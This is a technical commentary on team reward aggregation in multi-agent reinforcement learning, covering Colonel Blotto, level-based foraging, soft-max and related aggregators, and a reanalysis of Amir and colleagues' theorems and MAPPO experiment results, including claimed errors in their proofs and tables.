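In the team version of Colonel Blotto described earlier, only the colonels' combined force on each battlefield matters. If battlefield j is worth vⱼ, the colonels send a combined force of sⱼ and the opponent sends aⱼ, then the battlefield's expected score is

vⱼ · Pr(sⱼ > aⱼ)

The team reward is the sum of these scores. The gain is zero because N uniform colonels can match any combined force sⱼ on battlefield j by each sending sⱼ/N there.

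The outer rule makes no difference to this argument. Roberson's *The Colonel Blotto game* defines the payoff as the proportion of battlefields won, which is an outer mean. Noel's *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto* (2022) instead gives 1 to the player who wins more battlefields and −1 to the loser. If each player were a team of colonels, uniform teams would do as well as specialised ones under either rule.

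The argument requires troops that colonels can divide however they like. *Efficient computation of approximate equilibria in discrete Colonel Blotto games* (2018) distinguishes the continuous game, where players can send any fraction of their forces, from the discrete game, where they can send only whole numbers. Amir and colleagues cite Noel's paper for the game but analyse the continuous version. In Noel's version, each player has 10 whole coins to place on three battlefields and can place them in 66 ways.

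Specialists can have an advantage when coins can't be split. Suppose two colonels with 10 coins each face an opponent who always places 6, 6 and 5. To win all three battlefields, they need at least 7, 7 and 6, which takes all 20 of their coins. They can do this if one places (4, 3, 3) and the other (3, 4, 3). Two colonels with the same plan always put an even number of coins on each battlefield, so they would need 8, 8 and 6. That takes 22 coins, so they can win only two battlefields. If they could split coins, each would place (3.5, 3.5, 3) and they would win all three. The advantage comes entirely from rounding, so it matters less when the coins are small compared with the armies.

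Noel's results also show that neglecting a task is different from specialising. After a million games against one random opponent, the learning agent's highest-valued plans included (4, 0, 6) and (5, 0, 5), which abandon a battlefield. Against ten such opponents, where a player had to beat all of them on a battlefield to score there, its highest-valued plan was (10, 0, 0). These plans are very uneven across battlefields, but every colonel on a team could follow the same one.

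### Level-based foraging

Level-based foraging is a game in which agents move around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every food item has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it together if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) published code for the game and used it as one of their test environments in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*.

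Amir and colleagues analyse the case where all agents have level 1 and an item is worth its own level. An item's score then depends only on whether enough agents are working on it. This is nearly the same inner rule as in Colonel Blotto, where a battlefield's score depends only on whether the combined force passes a threshold. The two games have different results because troops can be split between battlefields, but each forager has to be in one place. If two foragers could each be half at one item and half at another, together they would collect two level-1 items while behaving identically. Since they can't, they have to go to different items to collect both.

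When all items have level 1, one agent is enough to collect each item, so the inner rule is a max. The reward sums over the items, so the pair is (mean, max) up to a factor of M. Agents collect one item per step if they all go to the same item, and up to min{M, N} if they spread out, so the gain is min{M, N} − 1 items per step.

For higher levels, Amir and colleagues treat groups of agents as single agents. If all items have level L and the agents can form N/L full groups, the gain in food value is

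L · (min{M, N/L} − 1)

Six agents facing three items of level 2 can split into three pairs and collect food worth 6. If all six go to the same item, they collect food worth 2, so the gain from splitting up is 4.

If every item's level equals the number of agents, N, collecting an item takes the whole team. The inner rule is then a min, because one absent agent brings the score to zero. Raising the item level from 1 to N therefore turns a (mean, max) game into a (mean, min) game, in which specialists earn nothing. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example with two agents and two items, where neither agent can collect anything alone. It also includes a larger map with six agents and four items, where each item's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels. If all six agents have the same level, two groups of three can collect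 two items at once. The team then benefits when the groups differ from each other, but not when agents within a group do.

When items have different levels, specialists gain if they can collect a combination worth more than the best single item the whole team could collect. For example, three agents facing items of levels 1 and 2 should split up, because they can collect both for a total of 3. If there is also an item of level 3, the whole team can earn 3 by loading it together, so splitting up has no advantage.

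The analysis simplifies the game by having agents stand on an item's cell, whereas in the benchmark they load items from adjacent cells. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows loading only from the four neighbouring cells, so if each cell holds one agent, at most four agents can work on an item. A team of five or more then can't all work on the same item.

The analysis also considers one step at a time. Over a whole episode, a group that collects one item can move on to the next, so it may still collect all the food but take longer. This happened in Dispersion, a task in which Bettini and colleagues placed four agents in the middle of four food particles. Agents with identical policies travelled together and ate the particles one by one. Agents with separate policies could go to different particles, although two sometimes still chased the same one.

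Foragers need to behave differently from one another to collect several items at once, but they don't need different networks. Papoudakis and colleagues gave their shared networks each agent's identity as an extra input. Shared networks earned slightly more than separate ones in level-based foraging, averaged over nine learning algorithms. This average difference did not appear statistically significant, but sharing helped more on tasks with larger grids or fewer agents, where rewards were rarer.

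## How the temperature of a soft-max reward changes what it favours

Min, mean and max are three points on a scale, and a designer may want a rule between them. An inner max, for example, depends only on the agent that contributes most to a task, so the reward doesn't change when the other agents adjust their effort a little.

McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, faced the same problem when training networks to find sounds in audio clips whose labels gave the sound but not when it occurred. If a clip's score was the max of its moment-by-moment scores, each training step depended on a single moment, and early in training that moment was more or less random. They replaced the max with a weighted average in which higher scores count for more. Amir and colleagues use the same formula for team rewards and call it the soft-max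 aggregator.

### A weighted average that runs from min to max

The soft-max score of a column of efforts x₁, …, x_N is

S = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where wᵢ = exp(t·xᵢ) / (exp(t·x₁) + … + exp(t·x_N))

The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between the smallest effort and the largest. Here "softmax" means the weighted average, although in machine learning it usually means the list of weights. The temperature parameter t sets how strongly the weights favour large efforts. A larger t makes the weights more unequal, whereas a higher temperature in physics evens things out.

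For the column (0.7, 0.3, 0), the score moves from the min to the max as t rises:

| t | −20 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.255 | 0.333 | 0.416 | 0.635 | 0.700 |

At t = 0 all weights are equal and the score is the mean. To see that it always rises with t, note that a small increase in t changes each weight at the rate wᵢ(xᵢ − S). Efforts above the current score gain weight and efforts below it lose weight. The score therefore changes at the rate

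dS/dt = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − S)²

This is the variance of the efforts, calculated with the soft-max weights. It is positive unless all the efforts are equal, in which case it is zero. An even column therefore scores its mean at every t, while an uneven column scores above its mean when t is positive and below it when t is negative.

### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents start with half their effort on each task, and then agent 1 moves an amount d towards task 1 while agent 2 moves the same amount towards task 2. Task 1 now has the efforts 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. After cancelling a common factor, their weights are proportional to exp(td) and exp(−td), so the score is

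0.5 + d · (exp(td) − exp(−td)) / (exp(td) + exp(−td)) = 0.5 + d·tanh(td)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. Task 2 has the same two efforts, swapped, and gets the same score. When both task scores are equal, any outer average returns that score, so the team reward equals it too.

| d | Efforts on task 1 | t = −1 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
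| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.546 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.439 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.712 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 |

At a soft-max temperature of t = −1, the agents do best by behaving alike, and at t = 1 or t = 5 they do best by specialising completely. At t = 0, specialising makes no difference to the reward.

For small d, the reward is about 0.5 + t·d², so its slope at d = 0 is zero for every t. Even at t = 5, a difference of d = 0.01 adds only 0.0005 to the reward. When two agents behave identically, the reward therefore gives no gradient towards separating them, and something else has to create the first difference. Separate networks with different random initial weights are enough, but d stays at zero if the agents share a network and receive the same observations.

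When t is positive, an initial difference d between the agents grows. The slope is about 2td, so if each learning step changes d in proportion to the slope, d grows by a roughly constant percentage per step. A smaller initial difference delays the split but doesn't prevent it. When t is negative, the difference shrinks instead.

The outer temperature τ works in the same way on a different kind of movement. Suppose both agents also lean towards task 1 by a common amount c, so that their efforts on it are 0.5 + c + d and 0.5 + c − d. The reward is then exactly

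R = 0.5 + d·tanh(td) + c·tanh(τc)

with |c| + |d| at most 0.5, because no effort can be below 0 or above 1. The inner temperature determines whether splitting up pays, and the outer temperature determines whether crowding onto one task pays.

If t and τ are both positive, the team can get stuck on the worse plan. With t = 5 and τ = 1, two agents who both work full time on task 1 earn 0.731. If one of them gradually moves to task 2, the reward falls to about 0.70 before it climbs to 0.993. Agents who learn by small improvements may never cross that dip. With τ = 0, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.993 without a dip.

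### How much specialists gain at each temperature

For teams with as many agents as tasks, Amir and colleagues give a formula for the gain (Theorem 3.4). It uses the score of a task that has one full-time agent and N − 1 absent ones:

σ(t, N) = exp(t) / (exp(t) + N − 1)

The heterogeneity gain is

- zero if t ≤ 0
- at least σ(t, N) − 1/N if t > 0 and τ ≤ 0
- at least σ(t, N) − σ(τ, N), or zero if that is negative, when both are positive.

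The bounds come from comparing the best uniform team with one specialised team, in which each agent takes a different task. In the specialised team, every task scores σ(t, N), and so does the team, whatever the outer temperature τ is. In a uniform team, all agents give a task the same effort, so t has no effect and the task's score is that effort. The best uniform team spreads its effort evenly if τ ≤ 0, which earns 1/N, and puts everyone on one task if τ > 0, which earns σ(τ, N).

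| t | N = 2, τ ≤ 0 | N = 2, τ = 1 | N = 4, τ ≤ 0 | N = 4, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.150 | 0.461 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.262 | 0.730 | 0.505 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.750 | 0.525 |

As t grows, the entries for τ ≤ 0 approach 1/2 and 3/4, the gains found earlier for both (min, max) and (mean, max). Making τ more negative doesn't increase these gains, but it lowers a half-organised team's reward.

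With two agents and two tasks, the formula for R implies that the theorem's lower bounds are the exact gains. Since |d| is at most 0.5, tanh(td) can't exceed tanh(t/2) when t is positive, and the same bound holds for c and τ. The best plan is therefore to put one agent on each task or, if it gives a higher reward, both on the same task. Specialists gain exactly when t is positive and larger than τ. An outer rule that rewards unequal task scores reduces their advantage, but removes it only if it is at least as sharp as the inner rule.

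For larger teams the bound can be too low, because the best specialised team need not have an agent on every task. With four agents, four tasks and t = τ = 2, the bound is zero, because the team earns 0.711 whether each agent takes a different task or all four work on the same one. If two agents work on task 1 and the other two on task 2, the team earns 0.752. A task scores 0.881 with two agents, compared with 0.711 with one, and the two covered tasks outweigh the two empty ones.

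### The same temperature means different things on different scales

The weights depend only on t multiplied by the differences between efforts, so the effect of a given t depends on the range of the efforts. If efforts run from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, a temperature of 0.05 has the effect that 5 had before, and a temperature of 5 makes the soft-max practically a max.

Amir and colleagues remark that soft-max hardly changes once the temperature t is above about 5 or below about −5. That is true for efforts of 1 and 0, where two agents score 0.993 at t = 5. In the navigation experiments, however, an agent standing on one of three goals has an effort of only 0.5 for it. If the goals are equally far apart and each has an agent on it, every column is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Such a column scores 0.409 at t = 5, less than halfway from its mean of 0.333 to its max of 0.5. It reaches 0.497 only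 at t = 20.

Adding the same constant to every effort leaves the weights unchanged and adds that constant to the score. So when closeness to a landmark is defined as D minus distance, the choice of D does not affect which behaviour is best, but the unit of distance does.

The score also depends on team size, because each absent agent still has some weight, and many absent agents together can pull the score towards the mean. For a team of N with one full-time agent and the rest absent to score 0.9, t has to be ln(9(N − 1)), which is 2.2 for two agents, 3.3 for four, 4.4 for ten and 6.8 for a hundred. McFee and colleagues had this problem with an earlier version of their method, which fixed t at 1. In a clip divided into 100 moments, no single moment could then have a weight above 2.7%, compared with 1% in a plain average. They solved it by letting the network learn the temperature along with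 its other parameters.

### Extra effort can lower the score

Raising one agent's effort has two effects on a soft-max score. The agent's own contribution goes up, which adds wᵢ per unit of effort. Its weight also goes up, which pulls the score towards xᵢ and adds t·wᵢ(xᵢ − S). Together they give the slope

∂S/∂xᵢ = wᵢ(1 + t(xᵢ − S))

For positive t, the slope is negative when the agent's effort is more than 1/t below the score. A small increase in that effort then lowers the average, because it shifts weight away from the agents who contribute more.

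With two agents at t = 5, the task scores 0.993 if one works full time and the other does nothing. If the second agent's effort rises to 0.2, the score falls to 0.986. The score keeps falling until that effort reaches about 0.74, where it is 0.944, and then rises to 1 when both work full time. Under a max, the second agent's effort would not change the score, while under a mean it would raise it.

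This violates the theory's condition that more effort must never lower the result. Amir and colleagues defend the condition as part of what makes a cooperative setting rational, yet they list soft-max as a suitable aggregator at every temperature.

Soft-max is a mixture operator, an average whose weights depend on its own inputs, and such an average can fall when one of its inputs rises. *Weighted Means and Weighting Functions* (Mesiar and Špirková, 2006) gives conditions under which this never happens. One sufficient condition is that the weighting function g satisfies g′(x)(1 − x) ≤ g(x) for all x between 0 and 1. For g(x) = exp(tx) with positive t, this means t ≤ 1, so up to that value soft-max never falls when an input rises, whatever the size of the team. With two agents, it can fall once t exceeds about 1.28, and this threshold drops towards 1 as the team grows.

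Whether an average should ever fall when one of its inputs rises depends on what it is used for. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, point out that in image processing one unusually bright pixel may be noise, so it needn't raise the average of its neighbourhood. But in a decision, an improvement on one criterion shouldn't lower the overall score. They propose a weaker requirement, that the average must not fall when all inputs rise by the same amount. Soft-max meets this requirement because its score then rises by exactly that amount.

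A soft-max reward can fall when one of the values it combines rises. In an inner rule with positive t, this flaw at least pushes in the intended direction, because it discourages an agent from putting partial effort into a task that another agent already covers. It is more of a problem in an outer rule with a very negative τ. Suppose τ = −5 and a team has learned to do only the first of two tasks. As that task's score rises from 0, the reward climbs to 0.056 at a score of 0.26, then falls to 0.007 at a score of 1. The team gets more reward for doing its one task badly than for doing it well, whereas a true min would give it nothing either way.

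### Soft-max is not always Schur-convex

Amir and colleagues also state that soft-max is strictly Schur-convex for every positive t and strictly Schur-concave for every negative t. A hand calculation that does not appear in their paper shows that the first claim fails for three agents at t = 5:

| Column | Total effort | Combined weight of the two lower efforts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0) | 1.4 | 5.4% | 0.965 |
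| (1, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.972 |

The first column majorizes the second, since moving 0.2 from the second agent to the third turns the first column into the second, but the first column has the lower score. At this temperature, the two lower agents affect the score mainly by reducing the top agent's weight. Weight grows exponentially with effort, so one agent at 0.4 and one at 0 reduce that weight more than two agents at 0.2 do.

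The derivative test for Schur-convexity, which compares the agents' slopes, shows when this can happen. Apart from a factor shared by all agents, the slope for an agent with effort x is exp(tx)(1 + t(x − S)), where S is the team's score. For positive t, the slope increases with x, as the test requires, as long as t(S − x) is at most 2. Efforts between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 below the score, so soft-max is Schur-convex up to t = 2 for teams of any size. It is not Schur-convex at t = 3, where (1, 0.2, 0) scores 0.8927 but (1, 0.1, 0.1), with the same total effort spread more evenly, scores 0.8934.

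With only two agents, a soft-max reward with any positive t favours unequal values. If the values are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, the reward is 0.5 + d·tanh(td), which rises with d, and the same holds for any other fixed total. This may explain why the failure with more agents is easy to miss, since the usual examples and the paper's plot of the soft-max gain have two agents and two tasks.

The same problem occurs in reverse at negative temperatures, because replacing every effort x by 1 − x and reversing the sign of t turns a score S into 1 − S. For example, at t = −5 the column (1, 0.6, 0) scores 0.035 and the more even (0.8, 0.8, 0) scores 0.028, although a Schur-concave rule would never score the first higher.

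### What still holds

The comparison with an even split holds at every temperature. This follows from the variance formula, and Mesiar and Špirková prove a more general result: a mixture operator is at least as large as the mean for all inputs if and only if its weighting function never decreases. Their proof treats the inputs as equally likely values of a random quantity. If larger values have larger weights, values and weights are positively correlated, so the weighted average is larger than the plain one.

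The main proofs use only this property of the inner rule. The averaging step in Theorem 3.2 and the small exchange in Theorem 3.1 both compare an uneven column with an even one, so the (1, 0.4, 0) example does not affect them. Both theorems hold with soft-max as the inner rule and a plain mean as the outer rule.

Both proofs still have a gap when the outer rule is also soft-max, because they assume that a higher task score never lowers the reward. The published proof of Theorem 3.4 relies on Theorem 3.2 and on the Schur-convexity of the outer rule, so it isn't valid as written. Theorem 3.4 is true, however, and a direct argument can replace the faulty steps.

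When t ≤ 0, each task's score is at most the mean of its column. The N column means add up to 1, so the N task scores add up to at most 1. It is then enough to show that no such list of scores can earn more than a uniform team does. If τ ≤ 0, the reward is at most the mean of the scores, which is at most 1/N. If τ > 0, write s for σ(τ, N) and consider the function

h(y) = exp(τy)·(y − s)

Between y = 0 and y = 1, this function curves downwards at first (if at all) and then upwards, and it starts out less steeply than the straight line that joins its two endpoints. It therefore never rises above that line, which gives

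h(y) ≤ −s + N·s·y

If we add this up over N task scores that total at most 1, the sum of the h(y) is at most zero, so the soft-max of the scores is at most s. A uniform team earns exactly s by putting everyone on one task, so specialists gain nothing. The same inequality confirms that s is the most a uniform team can earn when both temperatures are positive. This is the other place where the published proof relies on Schur-convexity.

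### Other rules with an adjustable parameter

Amir and colleagues list three other families that shift from favouring even columns to favouring uneven ones. For a column of N efforts they are

- log-sum-exp: (1/t)·ln(Σ exp(t·xᵢ))
- power mean: ((1/N)·Σ xᵢᵗ)^(1/t)
- power sum: Σ xᵢᵗ, for t > 0

Log-sum-exp is Schur-convex for positive t and Schur-concave for negative t, and the two power rules switch at t = 1. In all three, extra effort never lowers the score. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a close relative of log-sum-exp called mellowmax, which divides the sum by N before taking the logarithm:

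(1/t)·ln((1/N)·Σ exp(t·xᵢ))

These rules handle the problem columns correctly:

| Rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.4, 0) | (1, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-max, t = 5 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| Mellowmax, t = 5 | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.787 |
| Log-sum-exp, t = 5 | 1.001 | 1.004 | 1.011 | 1.007 |
| Power mean, t = 2 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| Power sum, t = 2 | 1.000 | 1.040 | 1.160 | 1.080 |

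Only soft-max falls from the first column to the second and rises from the third to the fourth.

Without the division by N, a task that nobody works on has a score of ln(N)/t, which is 0.69 for two agents at t = 1. This constant doesn't affect the best plan if the outer rule is a mean, because it adds the same amount to every possible reward, but it can change the best plan if the outer rule is a power sum. The constant also grows without limit as t approaches 0, whereas mellowmax approaches the mean.

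The slope of mellowmax with respect to xᵢ is the soft-max weight wᵢ. It lacks the second factor in soft-max's slope, which can turn negative, so increasing xᵢ never lowers mellowmax. Mellowmax at temperature t is also the average of the soft-max scores at all temperatures from 0 to t, because soft-max is the derivative of ln(Σ exp(t·xᵢ)) with respect to t. Since this average includes lower temperatures, mellowmax moves towards the maximum more slowly than soft-max as t increases from 0.

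With two agents, two tasks, an outer mean and t = 5, specialists score higher than agents who split their effort evenly, by 0.363 under mellowmax and 0.493 under soft-max. Near the even split, mellowmax rewards separating about half as much as soft-max does. When one of N agents works full-time on a task and the others do none of it, the task's score falls short of 1 by about ln(N)/t under mellowmax, but by at most (N − 1)·exp(−t) under soft-max. With two agents, a score of 0.99 therefore requires t = 4.6 under soft-max and t = 69 under mellowmax.

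The power mean has the advantage that its parameter t doesn't depend on the units of effort, since doubling every effort doubles the score whatever t is. Its disadvantage is that it is sensitive to a constant added to every effort, so a power mean of closeness depends on the arbitrary D. Also, for t ≤ 0, a single absent agent (a zero in a column) brings the score to zero, as it would with a min.

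The power sum isn't an average, and this can change the gain. In the earlier example, with a sum of squares inside and a plain sum outside, adding a second agent to a task doubled the task's score, and the gain was zero. The power mean with t = 2 takes a square root, so two agents on a task score only 1.41 times as much as one. With an outer mean, specialists then earn 0.707 and the best uniform team earns 0.5. The gains differ even though both inner rules are strictly Schur-convex.

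### What reinforcement learning already knew about soft-max

Soft-max has been used for longer inside learning algorithms, where it is known as the Boltzmann operator and combines the estimated values of the actions a single agent could take next. The algorithm uses the result to update its estimates, then repeats the calculation many times, each time with the updated estimates.

This repetition is safe if the operator is a non-expansion, which means that changing every input by at most some amount changes the output by at most the same amount. Max, mean and mellowmax are non-expansions, but soft-max isn't, because of the negative slope found above. The slopes of soft-max always add up to 1, so if one is negative, the others add up to more than 1. At (1, 0) with t = 5, the slopes are 1.027 and −0.027. Raising the first input by a small amount and lowering the second by the same amount therefore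 moves the output by 1.05 times that amount.

Asadi and Littman built a small decision problem in which the repeated calculation, using soft-max at a temperature of 16.55, had two fixed points. The standard learning algorithm SARSA kept moving back and forth between them. They also tested 200 randomly generated problems. With soft-max, the calculation failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in 8 of the 200 and had more than one fixed point in 3. Neither happened with mellowmax.

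The soft-max operator lacks the usual guarantee of convergence, but in practice this is often harmless. In a taxi game with several passengers, SARSA did about as well with soft-max as with a policy based on mellowmax. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) replaced max with soft-max in the value updates of deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to learn action values, and obtained higher test scores.

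The environment applies the team reward formula once per step, to that step's efforts, and doesn't feed the output back in. A soft-max reward therefore can't create several fixed points through feedback, but the agents still respond to its slopes, including the negative ones.

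## Learning experiments in one-step games

The theoretical gain compares the best possible specialised team with the best possible uniform team, but agents that learn by trial and error may not find either. Amir and colleagues tested how close learning agents come to these teams in a game made up only of the effort table. Each agent chooses its row, the team receives the reward, and the game ends.

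### One move and nothing to observe

The agents in this game observe nothing, including where the others are heading, and have no index numbers. A shared network therefore gets the same empty input from every agent and has to give them all the same policy. This brings network sharing as close as it can get to the theory's condition that all rows must be alike.

The experiments used MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the expected reward. When a game's reward is higher than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes the chosen actions more likely, but it limits how far a single update can change the policy.

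For each of the nine reward pairs, Amir and colleagues calculated the measured gain by comparing a team that shared one network with a team whose agents had separate networks. Two agents with two tasks played 6 million games, and larger teams played 12 million. The experiments with two and four agents used nine random seeds each and covered both divisible and indivisible effort. Those with eight agents on eight tasks and eleven agents on two tasks used eight seeds and covered only indivisible effort.

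### Small shortfalls when agents can divide their effort

The table compares the theoretical gains with the measured gains for divisible effort. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| (U, T) | Theory, N = M = 2 | Measured | Theory, N = M = 4 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (min, min) | 0 | −0.002 ± 0.002 | 0 | −0.003 ± 0.002 |
| (mean, min) | 0 | −0.002 ± 0.002 | 0 | −0.002 ± 0.000 |
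| (max, min) | 0 | −0.003 ± 0.002 | 0 | −0.037 ± 0.023 |
| (min, mean) | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.003 | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
| (mean, mean) | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| (max, mean) | 0 | −0.001 ± 0.001 | 0 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |
| (min, max) | 0.5 | 0.504 ± 0.007 | 0.75 | 0.690 ± 0.026 |
| (mean, max) | 0.5 | 0.496 ± 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.722 ± 0.002 |
| (max, max) | 0 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0 | 0.029 ± 0.006 |

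The two large gains occur where the theory predicts. Amir and colleagues write that the results for four agents match the predictions exactly, but that claim is too strong for this version of the game. Under (mean, max), the measured gain is 0.028 below the prediction, and the standard deviation is only 0.002, so noise between seeds doesn't explain the shortfall.

Under (mean, max), a uniform team of four earns 0.25 however it divides its effort, because its four task scores always add up to 1. The specialists must therefore have earned about 0.972 instead of 1, which means that the top effort on a task averaged 97% and the agents still put the rest of their effort into other tasks.

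Stray effort lowers the reward more under (min, max), where only the worst-covered task counts. No uniform team can earn more than 0.25 there, so the specialists earned at most 0.94. The uniform team can also earn less than its maximum, which it reaches only by dividing its effort exactly evenly. That explains how the measured gain for two agents could be 0.504, slightly above the theoretical maximum of 0.5.

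The small gains in the three rows with an outer max also follow a pattern. Suppose four separate networks all settle on the same task, but one gives it 99% of its effort and another 95%. An inner max uses the highest of the four efforts, an inner min uses the lowest, and an inner mean uses the average. Agents with a shared network all give the same effort, so the inner rule doesn't affect their score. Separate networks should therefore score slightly higher than a shared network under (max, max) and slightly lower under (max, min). The measured gains, 0.029 and −0.037, fit this explanation, although the published figures don't include the individual efforts needed to confirm it.

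### Exact gains and two failures when agents must choose one task

With indivisible effort, stray effort is impossible, and most of the measured gains equal the theoretical ones to the last digit:

| (U, T) | N = M = 2 | N = M = 4 | N = M = 8 | N = 11, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (min, mean) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4545 |
| (min, max) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (mean, max) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
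| (mean, min) | 0 | 0 | −0.094 ± 0.068 | −0.094 ± 0.0 |
| (max, min) | 0 | 0 | −0.75 ± 0.5 | −0.75 ± 0.5 |

The other four pairs have a measured gain of 0 in every game. The 0.4545 for eleven agents is 5/11, the score of the less crowded task when the agents split six to five.

The negative values for eight agents come from the two rewards that are above zero only when the whole team chooses the same task. Under (max, min), a team earns 1 if all eight agents agree and 0 otherwise. An average gain of −0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 fits six runs in which only the agents with a shared network agreed and two in which both teams earned the same reward. The value for (mean, min) fits the same split of runs, because agreement earns 1/8 there and three quarters of 1/8 is 0.094.

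The same two numbers appear for eleven agents, where at least one of them must be a mistake. With two tasks, agreement yields a reward of 1/2 under (mean, min), so each run should end with a difference of 0 or ±0.5. Eight such runs cannot average −0.094, let alone with a standard deviation of zero. Amir and colleagues write that the eleven-agent results match the theory precisely, so both cells probably repeat the eight-agent values and should be zero.

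### Why separate networks are slow to agree

Amir and colleagues attribute the negative gains to too little training and say that the gains rise towards 0 with more. They give no figures for the longer runs, but the odds make the explanation plausible.

If N agents each choose one of M tasks at random, the chance that they all choose the same one is 1/M^(N−1):

| Agents and tasks | Chance that all agree | Expected agreements in 12 million random games |
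|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 4 tasks | 1 in 64 | 187,500 |
| 11 agents, 2 tasks | 1 in 1,024 | about 11,700 |
| 8 agents, 8 tasks | 1 in 2,097,152 | about 6 |

The team earns nothing when only seven of its eight agents agree, so the reward doesn't guide the agents towards agreement until all eight have agreed by chance. The search is much easier for eleven agents with two tasks, which is another reason to doubt the negative values in their column.

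If agents with a shared network choose independently at random, they are initially as unlikely to all pick the same task as agents with separate networks. Their odds improve much faster, though, because any change to the network shifts every agent's choices in the same direction. If a shared network comes to favour one task with a probability of one half, all eight agents choose that task together once in 256 games. If eight separate networks each favour a different task just as strongly, the agents all choose the same task about once in 26 million games, more than twice the number in the whole training run.

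The learning algorithm may also contribute. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that two agents can each make a change that would raise the reward on its own, but the two changes together lower it. In the paper's example, each agent draws a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and learns where to centre the curve. The reward is the product of the two numbers. The centres start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward starts at −0.0625.

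Agent 1 has a partner with a positive centre, so it should move up. Agent 2 has a partner with a negative centre, so it should move down. The update limit in the example allows each centre to move by 1:

| Who moves | Agent 1's centre | Agent 2's centre | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
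| Agent 1, then agent 2 in response | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

The agents needed to end up on the same side of zero, but both crossed it and were still on opposite sides. Steps shorter than 0.5 would still have raised the reward, so the harm depends on step size. Kuba and colleagues base their algorithm, HAPPO, on the last row. Its agents update one after another, and each takes the earlier updates into account. In theory, this never lowers the team's return. MAPPO with separate networks has no such guarantee, so simultaneous updates may cause some of the trouble separate networks have in agreeing.

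### What identical agents can do by chance

The measured gain of exactly 1 under (min, max) is harder to explain than it looks. Agents with the same policy can still cover different tasks by chance, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. When M agents each choose one of M tasks at random, M! of the M^M possible outcomes cover every task, so the chance of full coverage is

M!/M^M

The chance falls from 0.5 for two agents to 0.0024 for eight.

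Two agents sharing a network that chooses task 1 with probability p cover both tasks with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, so training should lead the network to choose each task with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average. Specialists earn 1, so the measured gain should be 0.5. However, the published value is 1, with no variation across nine seeds.

In the instructions published with their code, Amir and colleagues list the scripts, reward pairs and seeds but don't say whether agents drew their actions at random when the teams were compared. The results suggest the agents didn't, because a shared-network team can only have scored 0 in every run if its agents all made the same choice, as they would if each took its network's most probable action. Under that rule, two agents whose network gives task 1 a probability of 51% and task 2 a probability of 49% both go to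 task 1 every time.

The next table shows how much this matters. The "random" column gives the average reward of a uniform team whose agents choose each task with equal probability, which is the best random policy they can share under these two rewards.

| Game | (U, T) | Specialists | Random | Difference | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 tasks | (min, max) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
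| 4 agents, 4 tasks | (min, max) | 1 | 0.094 | 0.906 | 1 |
| 8 agents, 8 tasks | (min, max) | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 11 agents, 2 tasks | (min, max) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 agents, 2 tasks | (mean, max) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 agents, 4 tasks | (mean, max) | 1 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.75 |
| 8 agents, 8 tasks | (mean, max) | 1 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.875 |
| 11 agents, 2 tasks | (mean, max) | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

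For eight agents under (min, max), random choice gives almost no reward, so the published gain is about right whether or not uniform agents can choose at random. For eleven agents with two tasks, specialists have almost no advantage, because eleven agents choosing at random will hardly ever all pick the same task. A shared network that keeps its randomness would therefore do almost as well as separate networks, though a designer who read only the published gain of 1 would conclude that the team needs separate ones.

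The measured gains confirm the theory as stated, because it defines a uniform team as one whose agents have identical rows, and agents that make identical choices produce identical rows. The gains don't measure how much a team loses by sharing a network when its agents can act randomly.

### An exponential loss, and when to expect it

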